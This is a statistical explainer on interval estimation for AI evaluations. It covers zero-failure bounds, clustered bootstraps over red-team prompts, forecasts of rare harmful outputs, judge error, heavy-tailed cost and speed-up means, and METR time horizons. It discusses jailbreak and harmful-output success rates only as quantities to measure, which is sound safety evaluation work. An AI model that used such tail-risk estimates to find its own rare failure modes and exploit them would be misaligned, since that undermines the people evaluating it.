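When no attempt succeeds, every bootstrap resample consists of 0s, so the ordinary and Winsorized percentile intervals both run from 0 to 0. The normal interval does too. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals, at 0% or 100%, for real models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics competition.

The exact calculation is simple. If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

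p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. This rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for 100 clean attempts. It puts the whole 5% error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% there, so it runs from 0 to 3.6%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning, which goes back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), to safety benchmarks. Ruling out a 1% harm rate with a 5% chance of error takes 299 clean prompts, meaning prompts with no harmful response. Kaur also calculates how far clean results shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For 1% against 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds on the higher rate, and 458 cut them to a tenth. For 0.1% against 0.05%, 520 clean prompts lower the odds by only 23%. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them large enough for common harms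 but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The rule of three requires approximately independent attempts. Suppose 20 attempts at each of 50 prompts produce no successes. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If each prompt either always succeeds or never does, the repeated attempts add no information, and the upper limit on the share of prompts that succeed is 3/50, or 6%.

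### Repeated attempts at the same prompts

If 50 prompts are each tried 20 times and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the overall success rate is 4%. Every prompt might have a 4% chance of success on each attempt, or two prompts might succeed all 20 times and the other 48 never.

Resampling the 1,000 attempts as if they were independent gives a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000), or 0.6 percentage points, whether the successes are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in two. Resampling whole prompts, each with its 20 attempts, also gives about 0.6 points when the successes are spread evenly, but √(0.04 × 0.96/50), or 2.8 points, when two prompts hold them all. In the concentrated case, the percentile interval is 0 to 10% from resampling prompts and roughly 2.8% to 5.2% from resampling attempts. Because every prompt in that case either always or never succeeds, an evaluator can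 also treat the data as two successes in 50, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.5% to 13.7%.

When two prompts account for all the successes, trimming the two prompts with the highest success rates and the two with the lowest removes the finding and leaves a mean of 0. The same trimming has little effect when successes are spread evenly. In a typical sample of this kind, 22 prompts might have no successes, 18 have one, eight have two and two have three, and trimming would lower the success rate only from 4% to 3.7%.

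Several published evaluations resample whole prompts, keeping all the attempts at each prompt together. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models use stored memories when they shouldn't, does this to get intervals for its failure rates. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compared intervals from resampling prompts with Wilson intervals that treated the individual observations as independent, using 50 prompts and 750 runs for each combination of conditions. The intervals from resampling prompts were appreciably wider.

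### Five resampling schemes compared

When each input has several runs, an evaluator can resample in several ways. In July 2026 the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of five of them. The simulated model assigns each input to one of four categories and is right 70% of the time. This single-run accuracy is the quantity to be estimated. For each setting, Indeed generated 2,000 data sets, drew 5,000 resamples from each and computed 95% percentile intervals. The table shows the results for 200 inputs, with five runs per input except in the first row.

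| Scheme | What each resample contains | Coverage | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Redrawn inputs, which have one run each | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Single draw | Redrawn inputs, with one of the five runs picked for each | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Cluster | Redrawn inputs with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical | Redrawn inputs, then five runs redrawn within each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Majority | Redrawn inputs, each with its most common answer | 0.0% | 8.9 |

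The single-draw intervals are too wide because they reflect the variation of a one-run score but are centred on a five-run average. The hierarchical intervals are too wide because run-to-run variation already contributes to the differences between input averages, and redrawing the runs adds it again. The evalstats package uses the hierarchical scheme for repeated runs.

The majority scheme fails for a product that runs the model once, because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question and there are only two possible answers, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. An interval around 78% is correct for a product that takes that majority vote.

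Indeed recommends the cluster scheme with three to five runs per input. The benefit of extra runs depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs. Compared with one run per input, k runs multiply the interval's width by

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

The simulation had a ρ of only 0.025, which exaggerates the differences between the schemes. In the red-teaming example with evenly spread successes, ρ is 0, and making twenty attempts per prompt instead of one reduces the interval's width to 22% of what it was. A hierarchical bootstrap would give a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 0.6. When two prompts account for every success, ρ is 1, the extra attempts don't narrow the interval, and the cluster and hierarchical schemes give identical results.

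The simulation also had at least 100 inputs and a success rate far from zero. The cluster bootstrap is less reliable when clusters are fewer or more lopsided. If 4% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, a sample of 50 prompts is equivalent to 50 independent attempts, and the coverage is again 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated small clustered evaluations, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. This model gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and estimates from the data how much those rates vary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published HiBayES, a more general framework of this kind for small evaluations with several levels of grouping. Such models keep unusual prompts in the data, but their intervals depend on the assumed distribution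 of success rates across prompts.

### Average, breadth and worst case

A red-teaming report can use "success rate" for several different quantities. The two versions of the 50-prompt example have the same average rate but differ widely on the other quantities.

| Quantity | Successes spread evenly | Two prompts hold all successes |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4% | 4% |
| Prompts with at least one success in 20 attempts | 56% | 4% |
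| Highest observed rate on any prompt | 15% | 100% |

The average is the right measure for the expected number of harmful outputs if users send prompts in similar proportions. An evaluator can trim it across prompts to describe a typical prompt, but should then call the result a core mean and also report the full mean.

The share of prompts that succeed at least once measures how widespread the weakness is. Each prompt contributes a 0 or a 1, so trimming can only distort this share, by the amount the formula above gives. If the prompts are independent, a Wilson interval over prompts is suitable, and for 28 out of 50 it runs from 42% to 69%. The share is defined for a fixed number of attempts per prompt. With 100 attempts instead of 20, the expected share would rise from 56% to 98% in the evenly spread case but stay at 4% in the other.

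The worst case is the highest success rate of any prompt, and trimming removes the prompt that determines it. The bootstrap doesn't work for the worst case either, because a resample of 50 prompts contains any given prompt only 64% of the time and can never contain a prompt worse than the worst one observed. The highest observed rate is also partly luck. The 15% in the table comes from prompts with a true rate of 4%. An evaluator could discover this by rerunning the prompts with the highest observed rates.

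Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt its own Beta distribution, updated with that prompt's runs. They simulate from these distributions to get an interval for the average rate, the worst prompt's rate or the number of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold. The intervals account for variation between runs on a fixed set of prompts, but not for the choice of prompts. When the researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the model's refusal behaviour was the same on nearly all of them, but they could still identify a few that the model seldom refused.

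The prior strongly affects the estimated worst case. With a uniform prior for every prompt, if all 20 attempts fail on each of 50 prompts, the estimated highest success rate is still about 18%, because the prior gives high rates some probability and any of the 50 prompts could have one. More attempts per prompt would reduce this figure.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran about 225 safety prompts between 20 and 100 times each, depending on the randomness setting for the models' outputs. Failure rates varied substantially between prompts. Models that looked similar after three or fewer runs per prompt had noticeably different failure rates after more runs.

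### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Estimating the worst case over millions of future queries requires extrapolating beyond the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using only the ten riskiest queries, which is the opposite of trimming. The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific output, this probability can be calculated from the model's probabilities for each word, so it can be measurably above zero even if no sampled response has shown the behaviour.

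The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

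The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. The upper tail of many distributions approaches a standard shape, the Gumbel distribution, for which this relation is linear.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two points instead of ten. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the straight line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The exponent is therefore 2.25 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. If the second probability were doubled to 2 × 10⁻³, the final forecast would nearly triple, to almost 6%.

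Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries above a threshold, and the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one response. They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, and so mostly described ordinary ones, was too low 72% of the time.

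An error of up to a factor of ten is large for a confidence interval, and the method does not produce an interval. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes the forecasts sensitive to the choice of evaluation set. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach by fine-tuning models so that forecasts of their tail risk become more accurate.

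Estimating the small probabilities is a separate problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweights them to estimate the original model's rate of misbehaviour. It found that harmful outputs from a model that appears safe can be rare but still common enough to occur at the scale of a real deployment. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge to recognise harmful outputs.

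### Comparing success rates

Two success rates can each have a good interval and still not be comparable, because error bars and trimming rules can't correct for a difference in what the rates measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons have this problem. In one of their examples, a rate of 89% was based on whether the response picked from 392 for each prompt succeeded, while the competing rate of 31% was based on one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392.

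The judge that decides what counts as a success is another source of error. If a is the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected observed rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

A judge with a false positive rate of 3% would report, on average, three successes in 100 attempts for a model that never misbehaved. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected observed rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system.

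*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harmfulness to identical model outputs. The choice of judge and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one case, which of two models appeared more robust. The test covered only two models and one set of English prompts, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The paper also reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found that many took their criteria from earlier data sets or judges without stating what the criteria were.

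Kaur raises a different objection, that a success rate alone doesn't measure how well a test separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a test succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed test cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed test cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

Judge errors provide one justification for the trimming formula. Solving the equation above for the true rate gives (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), where p is the observed rate. If the judge mislabels a share α of true successes and the same share of failures, this becomes (p − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the trimmed success rate. Trimming 5% from each end is therefore equivalent to assuming that the judge mislabels 5% of true successes and 5% of failures. An evaluator who has measured these two error rates, which will rarely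 be equal, can use them instead. Without such measurements, there is no basis for assuming that the three successes in 100 are mistakes.

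## Intervals for the mean when scores have long tails

Exact intervals for a success rate are possible because every score is 0 or 1. Costs and speed-ups have no such limits, and the trimmed and weighted schemes that stabilise them usually estimate the core mean. But a company that pays for every order its purchasing agent places needs the full mean. Several methods estimate the full mean, but each requires an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the scores.

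### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution. For example, if a program that becomes a million times faster is added to any population of programs with probability 1 in 10,000, the mean speedup ratio rises by about 100. A sample of twenty contains no such program 99.8% of the time, and then it looks just like a sample from the original population. An interval with 95% coverage in both populations must therefore usually contain both means, even when every observed ratio is ordinary. Because the rare ratio could be any size, the interval would have to be infinitely long.

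This result holds even when the variance is finite. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, point out that any rule that always returns a finite interval has coverage arbitrarily close to zero for some finite-variance distributions. Switching to the core mean doesn't help either. They cite a proof by Luo and Gao that, even if the ordinary values are normally distributed, no finite interval exists for their mean when both their variance and the share of outliers are unknown.

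Evaluators can avoid this problem by assuming known limits on the scores, a known bound on the standard deviation σ, or, as in *Can we have it all?* (2025), restrictions on the distribution's moments (averages of powers of the scores). Speed-ups can't be negative, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) assumes only that scores are non-negative. This is enough for a lower limit on the mean but not an upper one. A betting calculation of the kind described below gives a lower limit of 0.88 for the twenty speed-ups.

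Hammouda and colleagues also measure how hard a given case is. They define r as the largest fraction for which scores within σ√(nr/log(1/δ)) of the mean account for at least a fraction r of the variance, where δ is the permitted error rate, such as 0.05. The effective sample size is then nr, and the length of the best possible interval is proportional to σ/√(nr). Suppose that 5% of all programs score 21 and the others resemble the nineteen ordinary ones. The ordinary programs account for only 5% of the variance, and with n = 20 the cut-off excludes the 21s, so the effective sample size is about one. With n = 57 the cut-off includes them, and the effective sample size rises to 57.

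An evaluator can't learn r from the data and has to supply a lower bound for it. In simulations with lopsided mixtures, Hammouda and colleagues found that the t-interval had too little coverage. Their own interval, with the bound set to 0.25, kept its coverage but was wider.

### Infinite variance and smaller resamples

Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, showed that the ordinary bootstrap can fail for a mean when the variance is infinite. The variance is infinite if, for example, the share of scores above x falls in proportion to x^(−a) with a tail index a below 2. The largest few scores then remain a substantial part of the sum however large the sample becomes. The bootstrap distribution therefore depends on the few extremes in the sample, and another sample of the same size would give a different one. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap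 for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, confirmed that a few extreme values determine the shape of the bootstrap distribution.

Scores with a maximum always have finite variance, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most benchmarks. But with only twenty programs, the lumps around 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the same phenomenon. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) presents tests for detecting such failures.

One repair is the m out of n bootstrap, which Athreya himself considered, according to Arcones. Each resample contains only m scores, where m grows with n but m/n shrinks toward zero. The largest score then appears m/n times per resample on average, so it no longer dominates. Because means of m scores vary more than means of n, the evaluator multiplies each resample mean's deviation from the sample mean by √(m/n) if the variance is finite, or by (m/n)^(1−1/a) if the tail index a lies between 1 and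 2. The interval's endpoints are the sample mean minus the upper and lower quantiles of these rescaled deviations.

The repair therefore requires choosing m and knowing the tail. It is also less precise. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, note that methods based on subsampling give much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap. At n = 20 the bigger problem is where the interval lies. With m = 5, it runs from 0.4 to 2.6 if the variance is finite and from 0.0 to 2.7 if a is 1.5. Subtracting the quantiles turns the long upper tail of the resampled means into a long lower side of the interval, which is the wrong direction for speed-ups.

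### The unseen tail

The purchasing agent makes its $30 mistake on 2% of runs, so 36% of samples of fifty runs contain no such mistake, and resampling those runs cannot produce one. A typical sample without a mistake gives a t-interval of about $0.72 to $1.28, while the full mean is $1.58. The chance of missing the mistake falls to 13% at 100 runs and 1.8% at 200, but samples of that size can still miss rarer mistakes. Hammouda and colleagues use an example with 200 observations in which 1.5% of the population is unusual. Such a sample contains three unusual cases on average, but about 5% of samples contain none.

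An evaluator can account for costly mistakes missing from the sample if the loss from each one has a known limit. By the rule of three, fifty runs without a mistake are compatible with a mistake rate of up to 6%. With the $30 spending limit, such mistakes could raise the mean by as much as $1.74, so an evaluator could extend the upper end of the interval from $1.28 to about $3.00. Without a spending limit, the interval would have no finite upper end.

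The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) replaces the ordinary bootstrap with one that draws partly from a fitted distribution, so resamples can contain scores larger than any observed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* similarly uses extreme value theory to forecast from an evaluation set to unseen queries. It tested the approach on 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), using 30% for evaluation and 70% as a stand-in for deployment. Because so many of the queries were paraphrases, the test gives little evidence about entirely new kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues note that searching directly for rare failures can find some that are too rare to matter and miss others. Such a search also doesn't estimate how often failures occur.

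### Median of means

The median of means splits the scores at random into k blocks of m, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. One huge score can distort only its own block. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove an error bound in two steps:

1. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average lies within 2σ/√m of the full mean with probability at least 3/4.
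2. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the blocks do, which has probability at most e^(−k/8).

With k = 8 log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, the error is at most

σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from the effect of rounding. A 95% guarantee from this formula requires 24 blocks, which is impossible with twenty programs.

The programs can be split into five blocks of four. The block containing the 21 has an average of about 6.0 and the other four have averages close to 1.0, so the median is about 1.0. The median would be the same if the 21 were 41. At this sample size, the median of means discards the outlier just as a trimmed mean does, although it is meant to estimate the full mean. If 5% of programs reach that ratio, blocks must contain at least 14 programs for more than half of them to include a 21. With 24 blocks, that requires 336 programs.

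Uncertainty about the tail affects the interval only through σ. With exact binomial probabilities in step 2, the error for five blocks of four has a 95% probability of being at most 1.15σ. If σ is 4.48, the standard deviation of all twenty ratios, the interval is 0 to 6.1 after removing impossible negative values. If σ is 0.20, the standard deviation of the nineteen ordinary ratios, the interval is 0.8 to 1.2. The theorem requires the population's σ, which may not match either figure, and an evaluator whose sample missed the ratio of 21 would naturally choose 0.20.

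For a 95% interval, the ordinary mean has a smaller error bound than the median of means. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the mean's error by σ/√(nδ), which is 4.5σ/√n at δ = 0.05, while the median-of-means formula gives 9.8σ/√n. The median of means has the smaller bound only above a confidence level of about 99.4%. Such levels are useful when an evaluator makes hundreds of comparisons and wants all the intervals to be correct at once.

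The median of means also works when the variance is infinite, but its error then shrinks more slowly. If moments exist only up to order 1.5, the guaranteed error falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many runs.

### Catoni's estimator

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, takes a different approach, defining the estimate T as the solution of

Σ ψ(a(xᵢ − T)) = 0, where ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for u ≥ 0,

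and ψ(−u) = −ψ(u). Near zero ψ(u) is almost equal to u, so ordinary scores count as they would in a mean. Further out it grows only logarithmically. Huber's estimate also limits distant scores, but its cut-off depends on the spread of the data and not on n. Catoni makes a smaller as n grows, so that in large samples almost every score counts in full and the estimate approaches the full mean. Catoni distinguishes this aim from that of robust statistics, which may replace the mean by another measure of location.

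With the best choice of a, the error is at most

σ√(2 log(2/δ) / (n − 2 log(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For twenty scores and δ = 0.05, this is 0.76σ, compared with 1.15σ for five blocks of four. Both the bound and a depend on σ. For the speed-ups, σ = 4.48 gives an estimate of 1.81 and an interval of 0 to 5.2, whereas σ = 0.20 gives an estimate of 1.17 and an interval of 1.01 to 1.32.

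Catoni shows how to adapt the estimate to an unknown variance, but computing an interval still requires a known bound on the variance or on the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. In Catoni's experiments with samples of 100 to 2,000 from mixtures of two or three normal distributions, intervals could be over 25% narrower than those for the ordinary mean. Catoni concludes that the improvement is greatest for heavy-tailed distributions. However, *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) finds a noticeable bias in Catoni-type estimates when the distribution is asymmetric.

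Published AI evaluations don't seem to use Catoni's estimator or the median of means for their error bars. One reason may be that these methods require an outside value of σ.

### Corrections for skew

The t-interval does badly on skewed scores because the mean and the standard deviation rise and fall together. A sample with few large scores has both a low mean and a small s, so its interval is too low and too short. The bootstrap-t interval, which Hesterberg recommends for skewed data, estimates this effect from the resamples:

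1. For each resample, compute t* = (x̄* − x̄)/SE*, where x̄* and SE* are its mean and standard error.
2. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*.
3. Subtract the 97.5th percentile times the original SE from x̄ to get the lower end, and the 2.5th percentile times the SE to get the upper end.

For the speed-ups, resamples without the 21 have a mean near 1.0 and a standard error near 0.04, so their t* is around −23. The 2.5th percentile of t* is about −28, and the interval runs from 0.8 to about 30. The upper end is higher than any observed ratio. This is extreme, but it reflects a real danger, because a sample that misses the tail can have a mean many of its own standard errors below the full mean.

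The BCa interval uses the same resampled means but different percentiles. It adjusts the percentiles with a bias correction z₀, calculated from the share of resampled means below the observed one, and an acceleration â, calculated by leaving out one score at a time. The lower percentile is Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − â(z₀ − 1.96))), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and the upper one has +1.96 in place of −1.96. For the speed-ups, z₀ is about 0.12 and â about 0.15, which changes the percentiles from 2.5 and 97.5 to 9.5 and 99.9. The upper end of the resulting interval, 1.0 to 6.0, therefore depends on fewer than ten of 10,000 resamples. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), an evaluation tool, offers both BCa and percentile intervals and uses Wilson intervals for proportions.

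A formula without resampling is also available. Hesterberg's skewness-adjusted t-interval is

x̄ + SE × (κ(1 + 2t²) ± t), with κ = skewness/(6√n),

where t is the usual multiplier. It gives 1.3 to 5.5 for the speed-ups. A lower end above seventeen of the twenty ratios looks suspicious, and Hesterberg warns that the formula needs adjusting when small samples are very skewed.

Hesterberg simulated exponential populations, which have a skewness of 2, and found how many observations each method needs before each end of a 95% interval misses the true mean between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time. The bootstrap-t needed about 101, the skewness-adjusted t 220, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary t-interval around 5,000. The sample skewness of the twenty speed-ups is 3.8, so even the bootstrap-t would probably need more than 101 programs. None of these methods can correct for the long tail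 if the sample contains no large score, because the sample then shows no skew.

### Scores with known limits

If every score must lie in a known range, an interval can have guaranteed coverage at any sample size. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) describes this as a way around Bahadur and Savage's theorem. A benchmark's maximum score, a token budget or a spending limit can set the range. Suppose the evaluator of the speed-ups decided before the test to count any ratio above 25 as 25. The target is then the mean of the capped ratios, which equals the mean of the original ratios if no program exceeds the cap.

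Hoeffding's interval uses only the range M:

x̄ ± M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

With M = 25 and n = 20, the half-width is 7.6 and the interval is 0 to 9.6. Empirical Bernstein intervals also use the sample standard deviation. In Maurer and Pontil's version, the half-width is

s√(2 log(4/δ)/n) + 7M log(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first term is 3.0 for the speed-ups, but the second is 13.5, so the interval is 0 to 18.4. The second term shrinks faster than the first as n grows. With 1,000 programs and the same s, the empirical Bernstein half-width would be 0.7, compared with 1.1 for Hoeffding's.

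*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapts Bernstein's inequality to repeated runs on a fixed budget. The method runs every task once and a random subset of tasks a second time. How often the two runs disagree puts an upper bound on the run-to-run variance, and hence on the width of the interval.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain shorter intervals by testing every candidate mean in a betting game. For scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a gambler who bets that the true mean is below a candidate m has, after n scores, the capital

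(1 − λ₁(x₁ − m)) × … × (1 − λₙ(xₙ − m)).

Each stake λᵢ may depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and capital that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An interval can therefore exclude every m for which the capital reaches 20. The full method splits the starting capital between bets that the mean is below m and bets that it is above m.

A candidate mean speed-up of 10 becomes 0.4 after dividing by 25. With one of the method's default limits on stakes, each ordinary program multiplies the gambler's capital by about 1.45, and the program with a speed-up of 21 multiplies it by 0.45. Half a unit of capital grows to about 260, so the interval excludes 10. For a candidate of 5, it grows only to about 2.8, so the interval includes 5. The full interval runs from 0 to 7.4 and is shorter than the other two.

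The upper end still depends heavily on the cap. If the evaluator had allowed ratios up to 100, the same twenty scores would give an upper end of 23 from betting and 32 from Hoeffding. The lower limit of 0.88 above comes from betting that the mean is higher, with a fixed stake of 1/(2m) in the original units. This bet needs no cap, because nonnegative scores can't make the gambler's capital negative.

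Betting intervals also remain valid when an evaluator checks the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use them to estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and use earlier models' results to choose the next question. Poor predictions from those results make the intervals shrink more slowly but do not invalidate them. In some of their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more complex rules. Their accuracy scores are 0 or 1, so their experiments don't test how the method performs on costs with a high cap and a long tail. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) applies the same betting framework to evaluations that combine human and automated judgements.

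### Averaging logarithms

Benchmarks often summarise speed-ups by their geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm. For the twenty ratios, it is 1.14. Calculating a 95% t-interval on the logarithms and converting it back gives 0.82 to 1.60. If the ratio of 21 were 41 instead, the geometric mean would rise only to 1.18.

This stability comes from estimating the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean. In the geometric mean, a program that runs twice as fast and one that runs half as fast cancel out, which makes sense for measuring typical proportional change. But the geometric mean is always below the ordinary mean unless all the scores are equal, and more data doesn't close the gap. It also can't handle zeros or negative values, such as the purchasing agent's savings.

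An evaluator can convert back to the ordinary mean by assuming that the logarithms are normally distributed. The mean is then exp(m + v/2), where m and v are the average and variance of the logarithms. For the speed-ups, this gives 1.47 instead of the observed 2.0. The assumption is doubtful here because nineteen of the ratios are close together and the twentieth is far from them.

### Assumptions and intervals on the running example

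The table lists the 95% intervals for the twenty speed-ups, with negative endpoints raised to zero where the method's assumptions rule out negative means. As before, the intervals come from formulas and approximate resampling probabilities, not simulation. The theorems' guarantees do not apply to the rows that use σ = 4.48, because that value was taken from the sample for illustration.

| Method | Target | Main assumption | Interval |
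|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | Full mean | Sample mean roughly normal | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| m out of n bootstrap, m = 5 | Full mean | Large sample, finite variance | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| BCa | Full mean | Sample represents the tail | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| Bootstrap-t | Full mean | Sample represents the tail | 0.8 to 30 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | Full mean | Moderate skew | 1.3 to 5.5 |
| Median of means, five blocks | Full mean | σ = 4.48 | 0 to 6.1 |
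| Median of means, five blocks | Full mean | σ = 0.20 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Catoni | Full mean | σ = 4.48 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Betting, lower limit only | Full mean | No negative scores | 0.88 upwards |
| Hoeffding | Full mean | No ratio above 25 | 0 to 9.6 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Full mean | No ratio above 25 | 0 to 18.4 |
| Betting | Full mean | No ratio above 25 | 0 to 7.4 |
| t-interval on logarithms | Geometric mean | Mean logarithm roughly normal | 0.82 to 1.60 |
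| 10% trimmed mean, formula | Core mean | Few outliers at each end | 0.91 to 1.13 |

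## Time horizons: a fitted score that depends on a few tasks

One pass or failure can change a number from a fitted curve much more than it changes a success rate. The best-known such number is METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has an even chance of success. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs. In March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Dropping 34 of the 228 tasks lowers this estimate to about seven hours.

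### The formula

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which take people between one second and 30 hours. They belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or a researcher's estimate if there are no such times. Each model typically has eight runs per task, which METR scores as pass or fail. The chance p of success on a task of length t is modelled as

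p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, at which the curve gives a success rate of 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For each AI model separately, METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)),

where S is the share of runs on a task that succeeded and w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen tasks therefore has a total weight of 4, and a task with no relatives has a weight of 1. These weights limit the influence of large families, but dropping them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

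In terms of log-odds the curve is a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − β log t, with log h = a/β.

Dividing by β makes the horizon sensitive to the slope of the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 63% of five-hour tasks. Its horizon is then 9 hours if the slope is 0.9, 12 hours if it is 0.6 and 29 hours if it is 0.3. Every score is 0 or 1, but the horizon has no upper limit and grows faster and faster as the curve flattens.

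### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR computes the interval for each model with a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw families at random with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. Within each family drawn, redraw the tasks.
3. Within each task drawn, redraw the runs.
4. Recompute the weights and fit h and β again.
5. Repeat many times and form the interval from the fitted horizons.

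With 80 families, any one of them is missing from 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%. These omissions and repeats matter because few tasks are long enough to show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail. The current version of the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more when METR (2026) announced it in January, and only five of those had measured human times. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The curve therefore changes a lot depending on whether a resample has several extra copies of the families Opus 4.6 solves or of those it fails.

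The interval is also lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, because flattening the slope raises the horizon more than steepening it by the same amount lowers it. The upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

The double counting of run-to-run variation that Indeed found in a hierarchical bootstrap probably adds little width to time-horizon intervals. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by the fitted curves if runs were independent. Redrawing runs in those cases changes nothing. Redrawing tasks within families can cause the same double counting, and no published simulation seems to have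 measured how much this widens METR's intervals.

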